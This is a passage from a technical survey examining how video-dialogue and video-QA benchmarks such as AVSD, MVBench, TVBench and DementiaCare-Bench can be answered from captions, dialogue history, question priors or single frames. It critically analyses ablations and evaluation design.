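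*Bridging Text and Video* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) reproduces an AVSD dialogue in which the texts overlap in this way. In the caption, a woman climbs on a chair and starts doing something with the ceiling light, and in the summary, she is standing on a stool. The tenth question is what she is doing, and the correct answer is "standing on a stool doing something with the ceiling light". A system could assemble that answer from the caption and the summary without the video. The questioner probably took the summary's mention of a stool from this answer.

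Alamri and colleagues measured how well the questioners understood the videos. They collected four summaries of each clip from people who had watched it, then compared the questioner's summary and one of these four with the other three. The watchers' summaries scored 0.429 on CIDEr and the questioners' 0.297. The METEOR scores were closer, at 0.223 and 0.191. Alamri and colleagues conclude that the questioners understood the scene about as well as people who had watched it. The CIDEr gap is rather wide for that conclusion, and the questioners had also seen three frames, but ten answers evidently convey much of what happens in a thirty-second clip.

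### What each input adds on AVSD

Alamri and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of inputs. The history in this table includes the caption.

| Input | Recall at 1 | Recall at 5 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (general popularity of answers) | 1.66% | 8.17% | 28.54 |
| Question | 20.01% | 53.72% | 7.63 |
| Question, middle frame | 19.08% | 52.36% | 7.90 |
| Question, video | 22.32% | 59.34% | 6.86 |
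| Question, caption | 20.95% | 56.17% | 7.27 |
| Question, history | 32.76% | 73.27% | 4.72 |
| Question, history, middle frame | 32.98% | 73.26% | 4.73 |
| Question, history, video | 36.22% | 75.86% | 4.41 |
| Question, history, video, audio | 35.65% | 75.76% | 4.39 |

The model given the question and history but no video reached 90% of the best recall at 1. Adding the history to the question raised recall at 1 by 12.8 points, and then adding the video raised it by another 3.5.

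The conference version of the paper has the same results as the first preprint, plus the row for question and caption, but its conclusion is more cautious. In the preprint's abstract, Alamri and colleagues wrote that models must comprehend all the inputs "to perform well", and in the final version that models must use them all "to perform best". The table supports the second wording better, although adding audio slightly lowered recall at 1.

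Adding only the caption to the question raised the score by less than one point, so most of the gain from the history came when the earlier turns were added. No model received the earlier turns without the caption, so the table doesn't show how much the caption adds when those turns are present. Alamri and colleagues explain the value of the history by noting that 55.2% of the questions contain words such as "her", "they" and "it", which refer back to something. But earlier turns can also help by stating facts. If an earlier answer was "he waters a fern with a red can", a system can give the colour of the can without the video. The table doesn't show how much each of these two uses of the history contributes.

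It also doesn't settle how much the moving picture matters. Adding the middle frame to the history raised recall at 1 by 0.2 points, which is less than the standard error of about a third of a point on 19,680 test questions, while adding the video raised it by 3.5. But the frame and the video went through different encoders, the programs that turn pictures into numbers for the model. The frame's encoder, VGG-16, was trained on photographs, while the video's encoder, I3D, was trained to recognise actions, and the version used here was trained further on Charades, the collection AVSD's clips come from. Alamri and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the comparison.

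They also looked at questions containing words such as "after", "before" and "then". On these, adding the video to the question improved the mean rank from 7.31 to 5.98, a larger gain than on all questions. The video features therefore probably carried some information about the order of events. However, the models in this comparison were not given the dialogue history, and earlier answers might have supplied the same information.

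### The text-only task at DSTC7

The Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of research competitions, first included AVSD in its seventh edition. *Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog (AVSD) Challenge at DSTC7* (2018) sets out one task with video and text and another in which teams may use only the dialogues and the video descriptions. Systems had to write their answers instead of ranking candidate answers.

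*The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Kim, Galley and colleagues, 2019) reports results from both the seventh edition (DSTC7) and the eighth. People rated each answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). At DSTC7 the organisers' baseline averaged 2.848, the best system 3.491 and the human answers 3.938. The best system used both text and video, but Kim and colleagues note that models without video or audio also performed strongly. The organisers' earlier overview, *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (2019), had proposed, as future work, a closer analysis of how the dialogue text correlates with the video.

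One system did better on every measure without the video. *Multimodal Dialogue State Tracking By QA Approach with Data Augmentation* (2020) attributes this to links the system had learned between keywords in its input and words in the correct answers. Two other systems in the same comparison did slightly worse without the video, so the result may reflect how poorly this system combined its inputs.

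Only part of the text-only systems' success came from descriptions of the video. In *A Simple Baseline for Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog*, Schwartz, Schwing and Hazan trained a model that received only the question. On a test set of 733 dialogues, it scored 0.815 on CIDEr, compared with 0.766 for the official baseline, which had the video. Adding the earlier turns, without the caption, raised the score to 0.843, and their full system reached 0.941.

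They suggest several reasons. Questioners often asked how many people were in the video, and many clips show only one. They also asked whether the scene was indoors, although Charades consists of indoor activities. Some questions contain their own answer, such as one asking to confirm that the person is standing in a kitchen. Well-formed sentences also get higher word-overlap scores, even when the fact in them is wrong. Removing the caption would not remove these language priors.

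### A text-only system wins DSTC8

The eighth edition, whose results came out around the start of 2020, received 27 entries from 12 teams. Li and colleagues built the winning system on GPT-2, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. They joined the caption and summary, added up to three earlier turns (the number that worked best in their tests) and trained the model to continue the sequence with an answer. In the versions with video, the sequence began with numerical features of the picture and sound.

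The table shows the results for different inputs. CIDEr compares each answer with six reference answers.

| Input to Li and colleagues' system | CIDEr, DSTC7 test | CIDEr, DSTC8 test | Human rating, DSTC8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text, no video | 1.261 | 1.231 | 3.934 |
| All text and video | 1.282 | 1.226 | 3.895 |
| All text and video, extra training on video features | 1.308 | 1.240 | not rated |
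| Video and dialogue, no caption or summary | 1.052 | 1.022 | not rated |
| Video, dialogue and a caption the system generated | 1.022 | 0.991 | not rated |

The text-only system had the highest rating of any entry, within 0.07 points of the 4.000 that the human reference answers received. Its scores are the ones that Kim and colleagues list for the best system of DSTC8, so it won the video dialogue competition without receiving any video.

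The text-only system's rating is 0.039 points higher on a five-point scale, which doesn't show that the video did harm. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, each system would need roughly 5,000 independent ratings for that difference to reach two standard errors. On the DSTC7 test, adding the video helped a little. Kim and colleagues fairly describe the text-only and multimodal results as "almost comparable".

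The scoring method also limits what the near-tie with people shows. Li and colleagues explain that raters gave one overall score covering correctness, naturalness, informativeness and appropriateness. A fluent answer with a wrong detail might therefore still score well, especially if a rater had not watched the clip closely.

Removing the caption and summary had a far larger effect than removing the video. Without the text, CIDEr on the DSTC8 test fell from 1.226 to 1.022, even though the system still had the video and the earlier turns. Li and colleagues did not test the system on the dialogue alone, so it isn't clear how much of the 1.022 came from the video.

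This effect is much larger than the gain from the caption in Alamri and colleagues' table, but differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Li and colleagues removed the summary as well as the caption, their model was much better at using text, and a system scores higher on word overlap when it repeats phrases that the answerer had also read.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the human descriptions with captions that they trained the system to write from the video and sound. The system scored lower with its own captions than with none, which they attributed to its weak understanding of video. The human descriptions thus supplied information that the system could not extract on its own.

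### DSTC10 removes the descriptions and asks for evidence

The organisers changed the task for the tenth edition. Shah, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog and Reasoning*, observe that no written description of the video will be available when people use such a system. They add that the descriptions could distort the evaluation because some already contain parts of the correct answers, which makes the video unnecessary. A language model trained on a small, simple set of dialogues may also produce common answers without using the picture or sound, such as "two people" when asked how many people there are.

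The first reason is a good argument for removing the descriptions, but the second applies just as much without them, as Schwartz and colleagues had shown with their question-only model.

In the new task, systems could train on the human descriptions but did not receive them at test time. They also had to mark the part of the video that supported each answer. To make this possible, the organisers had people watch the videos, read the dialogues and mark the supporting segments. Most answers have a single segment.

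#### Training with captions for a test without them

Shah and colleagues used the captions in training through a method called joint student-teacher learning.

1. A teacher network receives the video, the sound, the dialogue, and the caption and summary. A student network receives everything except the caption and summary.

2. For each position in the answer, the teacher assigns a probability P̂ to every word y in the vocabulary, and the student assigns its own probability P. Training reduces the student's loss, which is the sum over all positions of

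   −Σ P̂(y | earlier words, sound, video, caption) · log P(y | earlier words, sound, video).

   The earlier words include the dialogue so far.

3. A second term penalises differences between the two networks' internal states halfway through the part that writes the answer.

4. A third term trains the teacher on the correct answers, so that both networks learn at the same time.

Suppose the teacher's input includes a caption describing a man watering a plant, and the teacher gives "waters" a probability of 0.8 and "moves" 0.2. A student that gives each word 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at that position, while one that matches the teacher has a loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. Ideally, the student would match the teacher by finding the watering in the video, but it could also use clues in the question or the earlier turns, and the loss would be the same.

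The table gives CIDEr for systems that received no caption or summary at test time.

| System | DSTC7 test | DSTC8 test | DSTC10 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' new baseline | 0.771 | 0.701 | 0.566 |
| Extended system with student-teacher learning | 1.051 | 0.957 | 0.869 |
| Extended system combined with an older one | 1.079 | 0.997 | 0.888 |

Student-teacher learning accounts for a small part of the improvement. On the DSTC7 test it raised CIDEr from 1.013 to 1.051. Adjusting the network's size and other settings had already raised it from 0.771 to 0.974. The combined system scored 1.079, close to the 1.094 of the best DSTC7 entry, which used the captions. But Li and colleagues had reached 1.308 on the same test with captions, so a large gap remained between systems with and without them.

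#### What the evidence requirement can detect

Shah and colleagues score the segments by intersection over union, which is the length of the overlap between the system's segment and the annotated one, divided by the total length the two cover. If annotators marked seconds 10 to 16 and a system marks 12 to 18, the segments overlap for 4 of the 8 seconds they cover, so the score is 0.5.

They tested two ways of finding the segments. One uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each moment of the video influences each word of the answer. It takes the average position of these weights and marks a stretch around it. This needed no training on the annotated segments, and it scored 0.361. The other is a separate network that learned from the annotations to predict where the supporting segment lies and how long it is. It scored 0.521. (With a second version of the measure,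 which compares all the marked frames at once, the scores were 0.380 and 0.550.)

The better method receives both the question and the answer and looks for a matching stretch of video, so it could find good evidence even for an answer the system had guessed, such as the moment at the door for "a key". The attention weights are closer to the process that produced the answer, but they scored much lower.

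A score of 0.521 is also hard to interpret without a simple baseline. In a thirty-second clip with a fifteen-second annotated segment, a system that always marked the whole clip would score 0.5. Some questions, such as whether anyone else appears, may well need the whole clip as evidence.

So the evidence requirement doesn't prevent systems from using the shortcut, and it reveals the shortcut only some of the time. If a system answers correctly but marks an irrelevant segment, there is good reason to suspect that it used something other than the video, but even a system that marks the right segment may not have used it to answer. A stronger test would blank out or replace the marked segment and check whether the answer changes. Counting an answer as correct only if its segment is also right would at least penalise unsupported guesses.

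Withholding the descriptions is the more effective of the two changes, since it prevents a system from copying the caption. But systems could still use the earlier answers, which also describe the video and came from a person who had watched it and read the script. Shah and colleagues' improved system made little use of these answers because they had cut its dialogue history to just the previous question. The rules allowed other teams to use the full dialogue.

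### Copying words from the input

A system that relies on descriptions sometimes copies from them even when they do not contain the answer. In *Information-Theoretic Text Hallucination Reduction for Video-grounded Dialogue*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2022) call this text hallucination and define it as indiscriminate copying from the input text without understanding the question. They trace it to the training data, in which correct answers often share words with the caption, the question or the earlier turns.

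In one of their examples, a man grabs a towel and some clothes and goes off screen. Asked whether he puts them down anywhere, the system answers "yes, he grabs a towel and clothes". The correct answer is that the video doesn't show it. In another, the question is what two people are wearing, and the system repeats an earlier answer, that they both have black hair.

Yoon and colleagues measured the copying by comparing answers with the input texts using BLEU. The systems' answers that they counted as incorrect resembled the input more than the reference answers did. They counted an answer as incorrect if its BLEU score against the reference answer was below 0.1, which probably includes some good answers in different words. This selection also somewhat favours their conclusion, because a system that tends to copy will match the reference answer poorly when that answer shares few words with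 the input.

Text hallucination occurs when a system takes the description shortcut but the caption does not contain the answer. The same shortcut gives correct answers when the caption does contain them, and these raise the average score, which hides the system's reliance on the caption.

Their remedy trains three models.

1. The response model receives the video, history and question, and learns to write answers in the usual way.

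2. The hallucination model receives the history and the answer so far, but not the question. Since it cannot know what the question is, it learns to reproduce phrases from the history that are likely to appear in an answer.

3. A plain language model receives only the answer so far, and learns grammar. Subtracting its internal features from those of the hallucination model leaves features that mostly reflect copying.

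Further training then makes the response model's features as independent as possible of the copying features. The measure of dependence is mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. It is zero when the two are independent. Yoon and colleagues estimate it with another small network and add it, multiplied by 0.01, to the response model's usual loss.

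With this penalty, their system's CIDEr rose from 1.311 to 1.335 on the DSTC7 test and from 1.263 to 1.304 on the DSTC8 test, small gains of about 2% and 3%. They also added the penalty to several earlier systems, including Li and colleagues', and every one improved, by between 0.016 and 0.056.

It is less clear that the gains came from less copying. CIDEr measures how well answers match the references, and that can improve for other reasons. A more direct test would be to compare the answers with the input text again after the extra training. The penalty also leaves the caption in the input, so a system can still answer correctly from it without the video. Yoon and colleagues report a remaining failure on sound, in which the system is asked "what kind of noise?" and just repeats from the history that it can hear some noise.

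A side experiment by Yoon and colleagues supports Schwartz and colleagues' point about questions that contain their own answers. The results were worse when the hallucination model also received the question, so that the penalty discouraged copying from the question as well. Yoon and colleagues suggest that copying from the question is useful because some AVSD answers are easy to infer from it.

### Captions that the system writes itself

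A system might also turn the video into text first and then answer from the text alone. Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *TAC*. TAC itself describes only sound, listing each event with its start and end times, such as a dog barking from 0.5 to 2.3 seconds. An extended version, TAC-V, adds visual information in several steps.

1. TAC describes the sound in twenty-second pieces, and a speech recogniser transcribes what people say.

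2. Another program compares each described sound with the recording and gives it a confidence score.

3. A model that accepts images receives two frames per second along with the list of sounds. It writes a combined description with times, and uses the picture to correct doubtful sounds.

4. A language model receives this description and the question, and answers. It never receives the video or the sound.

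The last step closely resembles Li and colleagues' text-only entry. Both answer questions about a video from text, so removing the video from the answering model would change nothing in either. Kumar and colleagues tested the approach on four benchmarks about videos with sound. The table covers three of them, all with standalone questions. It shows Gemini 3 Pro's scores when answering from descriptions by different systems, and the best score among the earlier models in their comparison, which received the video directly.

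| Source of the information | Daily-Omni | WorldSense | Video-Holmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions by Video-LLaMA 2 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 39.3 |
| Descriptions by Video-SALMONN 2 | 68.4 | 42.2 | 47.6 |
| Descriptions by TAC-V | 77.9 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| The video itself, best earlier model | 76.2 | 65.1 | 57.3 |

The first three rows use the same answering model, so the differences in score come from the descriptions. On Daily-Omni, better descriptions raised the score by 36.5 points. Language priors alone cannot explain the high score, since the model had the same questions and the same general knowledge each time. A run with no description would measure more precisely how much the model could guess.

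TAC-V is not using a shortcut in the way that the DSTC8 winner was, because it generates the text it answers from. If someone replaced the video with a different one, TAC-V's description would change, and if it mistook a watering can for a kettle, it would lose marks. An annotator's caption stays the same however well a system can interpret the video, so any system that receives the caption gets credit for a person's understanding.

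An input ablation should therefore test the whole chain from video to answer. Without video in its first stage, TAC-V has no description to work from, so its score should fall to what it can achieve from the question alone. In contrast, removing the video from Li and colleagues' system left its rating essentially unchanged.

A caption can let a system answer without the video whether a person or a machine wrote it. If a benchmark's designers generated captions with a strong video model and gave them to every entrant, systems could answer from those captions just as they can from AVSD's scripts. A system's own description could also be unfair if it drew on the correct answer, as AVSD's summaries probably did.

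Answering from text still arguably misses part of what a video benchmark should measure. A question about the exact path of a hand or the expression on a face may depend on details missing from the description. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a better answering model stops helping when the description omits the evidence it needs. This may partly explain why TAC-V trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6.5 points on WorldSense, although Gemini may simply recognize sights and sounds more accurately. If a caption-based system does as well as any other, the benchmark's questions are probably mostly about things that are easy to put into words. This limits what the benchmark covers, but the system still had to work out the answers from the video.

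The same distinction applies to earlier answers in a dialogue. A reference history gives every system the same answers from a person who watched the video. With a self-generated history, as in VideoMemBench, a model may reuse its earlier answer instead of looking at the video again, but this helps only if it answered correctly the first time.

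## Answering from a single frame

A system without captions or earlier answers has to use the video, but may need very little of it. In the imagined clip, one frame is enough to show the colour of the watering can. Counting the objects the man picks up takes several frames, in any order. The order matters only for a question such as whether he closes the front door before or after he waters the fern.

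Some questions can be answered without any frames, some need frames but in any order, and some need frames in their original order. To find out which kind a question is, researchers give a model more and more of the video and record the least it needs to answer correctly.

1. *No frames.* This is the blind test.

2. *One frame.* A correct answer suggests that a still picture is enough.

3. *Shuffled frames.* The model receives all the sampled frames in random order. If it still answers correctly, the question probably doesn't depend on the order of events.

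4. *Ordered frames.* If the model succeeds only here, the order probably matters.

Some researchers also play the frames backwards. If the original video shows a man putting on a jacket, a model that follows the order of events will then report that he took it off. Its accuracy on such questions should fall below chance, whereas shuffling the frames should only lower it to about chance.

Shuffling a video's frames can fail as a test of whether a question depends on their order. If each frame carries a timestamp, the model can put the frames back in order, so the timestamps have to be removed or reassigned. A capable model might also restore the order by common sense, since people unlock a door before they walk through it.

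The result of a one-frame test depends on the choice of frame. A random frame may be blurred or show an empty hallway, so a wrong answer may only reflect bad luck. Always taking the middle frame makes the test repeatable, but that frame may be just as uninformative. Choosing the most useful frame gives the highest score, but requires a person or a program to identify it.

### The atemporal probe

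In *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, the atemporal probe, to choose the frame. It relies on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers that are similar when a text describes a picture well.

1. The probe samples a few frames at random, and CLIP encodes each one separately.

2. A network with at most three layers receives the encoded frames and the question, but no information about the order of the frames. It gives each frame a score.

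3. The probe keeps one frame and discards the rest.

4. It picks the answer whose encoding best matches that frame. Training changes only the network that chooses the frame, and CLIP stays as it was.

The table compares the probe with a random frame and with the best competing video model on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In MSR-VTT-MC, the model chooses which of five captions fits a video. How2QA uses instructional videos, and NExT-QA has questions about causes and the order of events.

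| Accuracy | MSR-VTT-MC | How2QA | NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| One random frame | 84.8% | 50.1% | 43.7% |
| One frame chosen by the probe | 93.2% | 65.1% | 49.2% |
| Best competing video model | 92.1% | 60.9% | 50.4% |

On MSR-VTT-MC, even a random frame is nearly enough to answer the questions. On NExT-QA, the single-frame probe trailed the video model by 5.4 points on questions about time but led it by 1.5 points on questions about causes. Buch and colleagues give the example of a question about how something happened that can be answered from one clear frame of a child on a cycle. They also found that counting questions can often be answered from one frame that shows enough of the items.

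The video models of 2022 got about half the questions on NExT-QA wrong, however, so matching them is a low bar. The result shows that those models gained little from the order of events, but it does not show that the questions they missed can be answered without knowing that order.

Buch and colleagues then used several probes to select the NExT-QA questions that seemed unanswerable from one frame. On these, the probe scored 20.2%, about chance, while HGA, a video model, scored 44.1%. The comparison favours HGA because the questions were selected for being hard for probes. Still, HGA had scored 49.7% on the full benchmark, so it lost only 5.6 points, while the probe lost 29. HGA was evidently using information from the video that the probe could not get.

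#### Why the best frame can mislead

In a preliminary test, Buch and colleagues also used an oracle, which chose the frame using the correct answer. No real system has that information. Even with few frames to choose from, the oracle's accuracy was competitive with that of the best video models.

An oracle can overstate the shortcut simply by giving the model many attempts. Suppose a model guesses at random among five options and makes a fresh guess for each of n frames. The chance that at least one guess is right is

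1 − (4/5)ⁿ,

which is 59% for 4 frames and 97% for 16. Guesses on frames from the same video are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but some of it remains.

Choosing the frame can also give away the hard part of the answer. Suppose the question is "What does the man do right after he puts down the can?" and he next opens a window. A still of him at the window makes the question look easy, but only someone who knows the order of events can tell that it is the right still.

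The trained probe avoids the first problem because it isn't given the correct answer at test time. It isn't given the order of the frames either, but it compares all the sampled frames before keeping one. Its success on a question therefore shows that the question can be answered without frame order, but not that a person shown only one frame could answer it.

### Training on one frame

The "single frame" in the title of *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (Lei, Berg and Bansal, 2022) refers to training. The paper's model, Singularity, receives one random frame per video at each training step. At test time it receives 12 frames, or 32 for longer videos, and combines them without information about their order.

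Lei and colleagues compared Singularity with a version that trains on four frames and uses their order. Both were first trained on about 17 million images and videos paired with text. On two sets of open-ended questions about videos, MSRVTT-QA and ActivityNet-QA, Singularity scored 43.5% and 43.1%, and the four-frame version scored 43.9% and 44.1%. On DiDeMo, where a system must find the video that fits a description, Singularity was slightly ahead, with a recall at 1 of 53.9% against 53.1%.

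Lei and colleagues tested whether the near-ties arose because the four-frame version was bad at using order. They built two retrieval tasks from Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. In one task, the descriptions leave out the objects, as in "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it". With a smaller training set of 5 million items, recall at 1 on this task was 42.0% for Singularity and 77.0% for the four-frame version. When the descriptions named the objects, the scores were 36.4% and 44.1%. The four-frame version could thus use order when a task required it, which makes the near-ties elsewhere good evidence about those datasets.

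The gap also depends on how much the models were trained on images and videos with text. Without any such training, the four-frame version scored 6.1 points higher than the single-frame version on MSRVTT retrieval, and the gap generally shrank as the training data grew. Lei and colleagues suggest that predictions from single frames are noisy, and that more training helps a model handle the noise.

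### MVBench and its replacement

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed *MVBench* so that a single frame would not be enough to answer its questions. They took tasks about still pictures and added movement or time, so "Is the man on the stage?" became "What direction is the man moving?" The benchmark has 20 tasks with 200 multiple-choice questions each, based on 11 public video datasets. ChatGPT wrote questions from the datasets' annotations and, for some tasks, also wrote the answer options.

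Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Time* that many of these questions can be answered without knowing the order of events, and some without the video. They built TVBench as a replacement. The table shows two models' average accuracy on both benchmarks.

| Input | MVBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro | MVBench, Tarsier-34B | TVBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro | TVBench, Tarsier-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
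| Chance | 27.3% | 27.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Text only | 38.2% | 35.7% | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| One random frame | 48.5% | 45.1% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| Shuffled frames | 56.8% | 61.2% | 36.1% | 38.0% |
| Reversed frames | 53.1% | 67.7% | 27.0% | 27.2% |
| Ordered frames | 60.5% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 55.5% |

On MVBench, Tarsier-34B scored 40.3 points above chance with the full video. The text alone accounts for 8.4 of these points, one random frame adds 9.4, the remaining frames in random order add 16.1, and the correct order adds only 6.4. Cores and colleagues use "spatial bias" both for questions that one frame can answer and for questions that can still be answered when the frames are shuffled. The distinction matters for this model because the remaining frames, even shuffled, helped more than the single frame did. This may be partly because the model was trained on five times as much video data as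 image data.

On TVBench, the correct frame order accounts for 17.5 of the model's 22.2 points above chance. Reversing the frames pushes both models below chance, as expected if they were following the order of events.

The TVBench results also help to interpret the MVBench ones. If shuffling the frames barely lowers a model's score, the questions may not depend on order, or the model may be unable to use it. Tarsier-34B can clearly use order, so its small loss on MVBench reflects the questions. VideoChat2, which Li, Wang and colleagues released with MVBench, lost only 1.2 points on that benchmark when Cores and colleagues shuffled the frames. But it scored close to chance on TVBench even with the frames in order, so its small loss is weak evidence about MVBench's questions.

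#### How the questions changed

Many MVBench questions have wrong options describing events that never occur in the video. For one question about how the scene changes, the correct answer is "From prison to the bus" and one wrong option is "From work to the gym". A single frame of the prison is enough to pick the correct answer. Cores and colleagues kept the question and the correct answer but replaced the wrong options with "From the bus to prison", so that both options fit any single frame.

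They applied the same idea across ten tasks:

- "What did the person do first?" has two options, and the person does both things in the video.
- Questions about similar actions pair opposites, such as putting on a jacket and taking it off.
- Questions about how many objects are moving at the start use clips in which ignoring the words "when the video begins" leads to a wrong answer.
- Questions about direction always have the same four options, and each is correct a quarter of the time.

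This last rule removes a weakness of MVBench, where "3" was the correct answer to 90 of the 200 questions about how many times someone did something. Cores and colleagues also dropped questions about television series, which a model could answer from knowledge of the show. In a sample of 400 videos, people answered 94.8% of the questions correctly.

TVBench still contains some single-frame cues. On its 437 questions about what a person did first, GPT-4o scored 62.1% with one random frame and Tarsier-34B scored 61.0%. Chance is 50%, and both models scored within two points of chance with the text alone. A lead of 11 or 12 points on that many questions is far too large to be luck. Perhaps a frame showing the state of the room hints at what has already happened.

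Most video models scored near chance in the original study, but in a November 2026 update, Cores and colleagues report 87.35% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 86.71% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The update has no new text-only, one-frame or shuffled scores. The balanced options make it hard to guess from the text, but newer models may be better at exploiting cues like the ones in the "first action" questions. Testing the same models on one frame would show how much of the improvement comes from following events.

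### Sorting questions by what they need

Average scores show that a benchmark has a problem, but not which questions cause it. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions by how GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer them. If both models answer correctly without the video, the question counts as answerable by a language model. If both answer correctly with the frames in order and after two random shuffles, the question is "semantic", like one about the speed on a car's dashboard. If either model answers correctly with ordered frames but fails after shuffling, the question is "temporal". The remaining questions go into a leftover group.

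Lucky guesses can satisfy the rule for temporal questions. If a question is too hard for both models and they guess at random among four options each time, each model has a 19% chance of being right with the ordered frames and wrong after one shuffle. The chance that at least one model does so is 34%, so about a third of such questions would count as temporal without any evidence that order matters.

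*DementiaCare-Bench* uses a stricter procedure. It has 2,023 multiple-choice questions about 94 clips from caregiver-training videos, in which actors play people with dementia. GPT-4o attempted every question with no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames. Under each condition, it had to answer correctly in all five attempts, with the answer options in a different order each time. Language models had written the questions with a particular grade in mind, so the intended grade can be compared with the result.

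| Least visual input needed | Intended | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| No frames | 12.4% | 49.8% |
| Frames in any order | 9.9% | 15.9% |
| Ordered frames | 77.7% | 34.8% |

(The published measured shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

More than half of the questions meant to require ordered frames did not require them. According to the study, this happened because the models wrote the questions from a written record of each clip, and a question based on a description of events can often be answered from text.

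Even the 34.8% may be too high, because requiring five correct answers out of five tends to push questions into higher grades. If GPT-4o answers a question correctly 70% of the time regardless of the input, it passes a given condition only 17% of the time. Of the questions like this that stay in the benchmark because GPT-4o passes at least one condition, about 19% would get the "ordered frames" label by luck.

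The labels also depend on GPT-4o. On a held-out set of 297 questions, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 55.3% of the supposedly order-dependent questions correctly without any frames and 72.7% with 32 frames. On the questions that need frames in any order, its accuracy rose from 20.9% to 69.6%, so it relied on the video much more for these than for the supposedly order-dependent ones. Using several models to assign the labels, as recommended in the study, would help. It would also help with the loss of questions GPT-4o could not answer, all of which the benchmark discards.

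#### Clinical knowledge and the caregiver on screen

Qwen3-VL-32B had a perfect score on clinical safety without frames, but only 50% on judging the caregiver. The safety questions are about what a caregiver should do in general, whereas judging the caregiver means choosing between two answers about a particular clip.

The 50% follows from the design. Of the 56 source videos, 38 each show an incident twice, once with a common but unhelpful response and once with the response that experts recommend. The question is worded the same for both clips, but the correct answers differ. A model that doesn't have the video and gives the same answer both times will be right about one clip and wrong about the other.

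This score is good evidence that these questions need the video. *DementiaCare-Bench* concludes from it that the model cannot recognise whether the caregiver followed the training, which is too strong because the model had not received the clip. Only a test with the frames could show whether the model has this ability.

The benchmark's overall scores are also hard to interpret when models are given frames, because half the questions need no video and the average can hide nearly everything about how well a model uses it. Six of the 12 models tested did better with no frames than with any number from 8 to 128. Gemma-3-27B, the best model with frames, scored 85.1% with them and 84.8% without them.

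### Static questions in a conversation

People who talk about a video naturally ask static questions, such as where the scene takes place, what colour something is and how many people there are. AVSD's questioners asked about furniture and clothes until its designers changed the instructions. Adding the middle frame to the dialogue history barely improved the score on AVSD.

Some of these questions look static but need more than one frame. A single frame is enough to count the people only if everyone is in it. If a woman leaves before a man arrives, the system has to combine two frames, although their order doesn't matter. In a conversation, a question that looks static can also depend on the order of events. "What colour is it?" needs only one frame once the object is known, but if "it" is the first thing the man picked up, identifying the object depends on the order in which he picked things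 up. A reference history already identifies the object, but a self-generated history may identify the wrong one.

A benchmark for an assistant should include static questions, since a visually impaired user may well want to know the colour of a coat, and leaving such questions out would make the conversations unnatural. But they should not dominate the score of a benchmark meant to measure whether systems follow events. TVBench excludes them as far as possible, but its questions are formulaic as a result, and few people would ask them in conversation. For dialogue, it seems better to keep static questions, label them and report their scores separately.

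Few recent multi-turn benchmarks report the one-frame and shuffled-frame scores needed to test whether a single frame is enough. Designers more often vary the number of frames, as Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) did in *MT-Video-Bench*. Hu and colleagues found that all 13 models in their frame-count test did better with 64 frames than with 16, but they tried no number lower than 16.

Extra frames can raise accuracy because they make it more likely that one frame contains the answer, so a gain does not show that order matters. Nor does it show that a model has connected the picture with the question. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) tested this connection with questions about what particular characters in long videos were wearing. With 32 frames instead of 16, one Qwen model became better at recognising clothes but not at telling whose they were. Its accuracy rose from 37.2% to 46.0%,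 but its sensitivity to a change of the character's name in the question went from 30.6% to 28.2%.

#### Hiding the frames that matter

*The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on multi-turn questions. The researchers gave models 24 frames, a vague question, such as which object the user was thinking of, and clues that together identified the answer. They presented the clues either all at once or one per turn. They then replaced some frames with grey images, choosing either frames that showed the relevant events or the same number of other frames.

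If a model depends on the relevant frames, removing them should lower its accuracy more than removing other frames. With all the clues in one paragraph, this difference in accuracy averaged 15.0 points across seven models. With one clue per turn, it was 5.7 points, but it rose to 13.7 when Suresh and colleagues deleted the models' earlier replies from the conversation.

Lower accuracy in conversation could explain part of the drop, since a model that is often wrong has fewer correct answers to lose, but it can't easily explain all of it. For Qwen3-VL-8B, deleting the replies raised accuracy by 6.2 points but raised the difference between the two kinds of greying by 17.9. The models apparently relied on their earlier replies instead of the frames. But this finding is about the models' behaviour, and at least 12 of the 24 frames were always visible, so it doesn't show how many of the questions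 could be answered from a single frame.

A one-frame test for dialogue would also have to control for the dialogue history. Earlier answers can give the order of events, as in "he waters the fern and then puts the can on the windowsill". A system with that answer in its history can say what happened last even if the frames are shuffled, so the question would wrongly appear not to depend on order. Running the one-frame and shuffled tests with and without the history would separate the effect of the history from that of the frames.

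The scoring needs the same care, because many dialogue benchmarks ask for free-form answers. On MSVD-QA, a set of open-ended questions about short videos, Cores and colleagues had Llama 3 answer from the question alone. Its accuracy was 29.1% when GPT-3.5 judged the answers and 51.9% when Llama 3 judged its own. Current judges are probably more reliable, but a difference that large could make the same benchmark look sound or badly flawed, depending on the judge.

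## Answering without the earlier turns

People who talk about a video use words such as "he", "it" and "the other one", but a system does not always need the earlier turns to work out what these words refer to. Whether it does depends on what else is in the scene.

### Pronouns and real dependence

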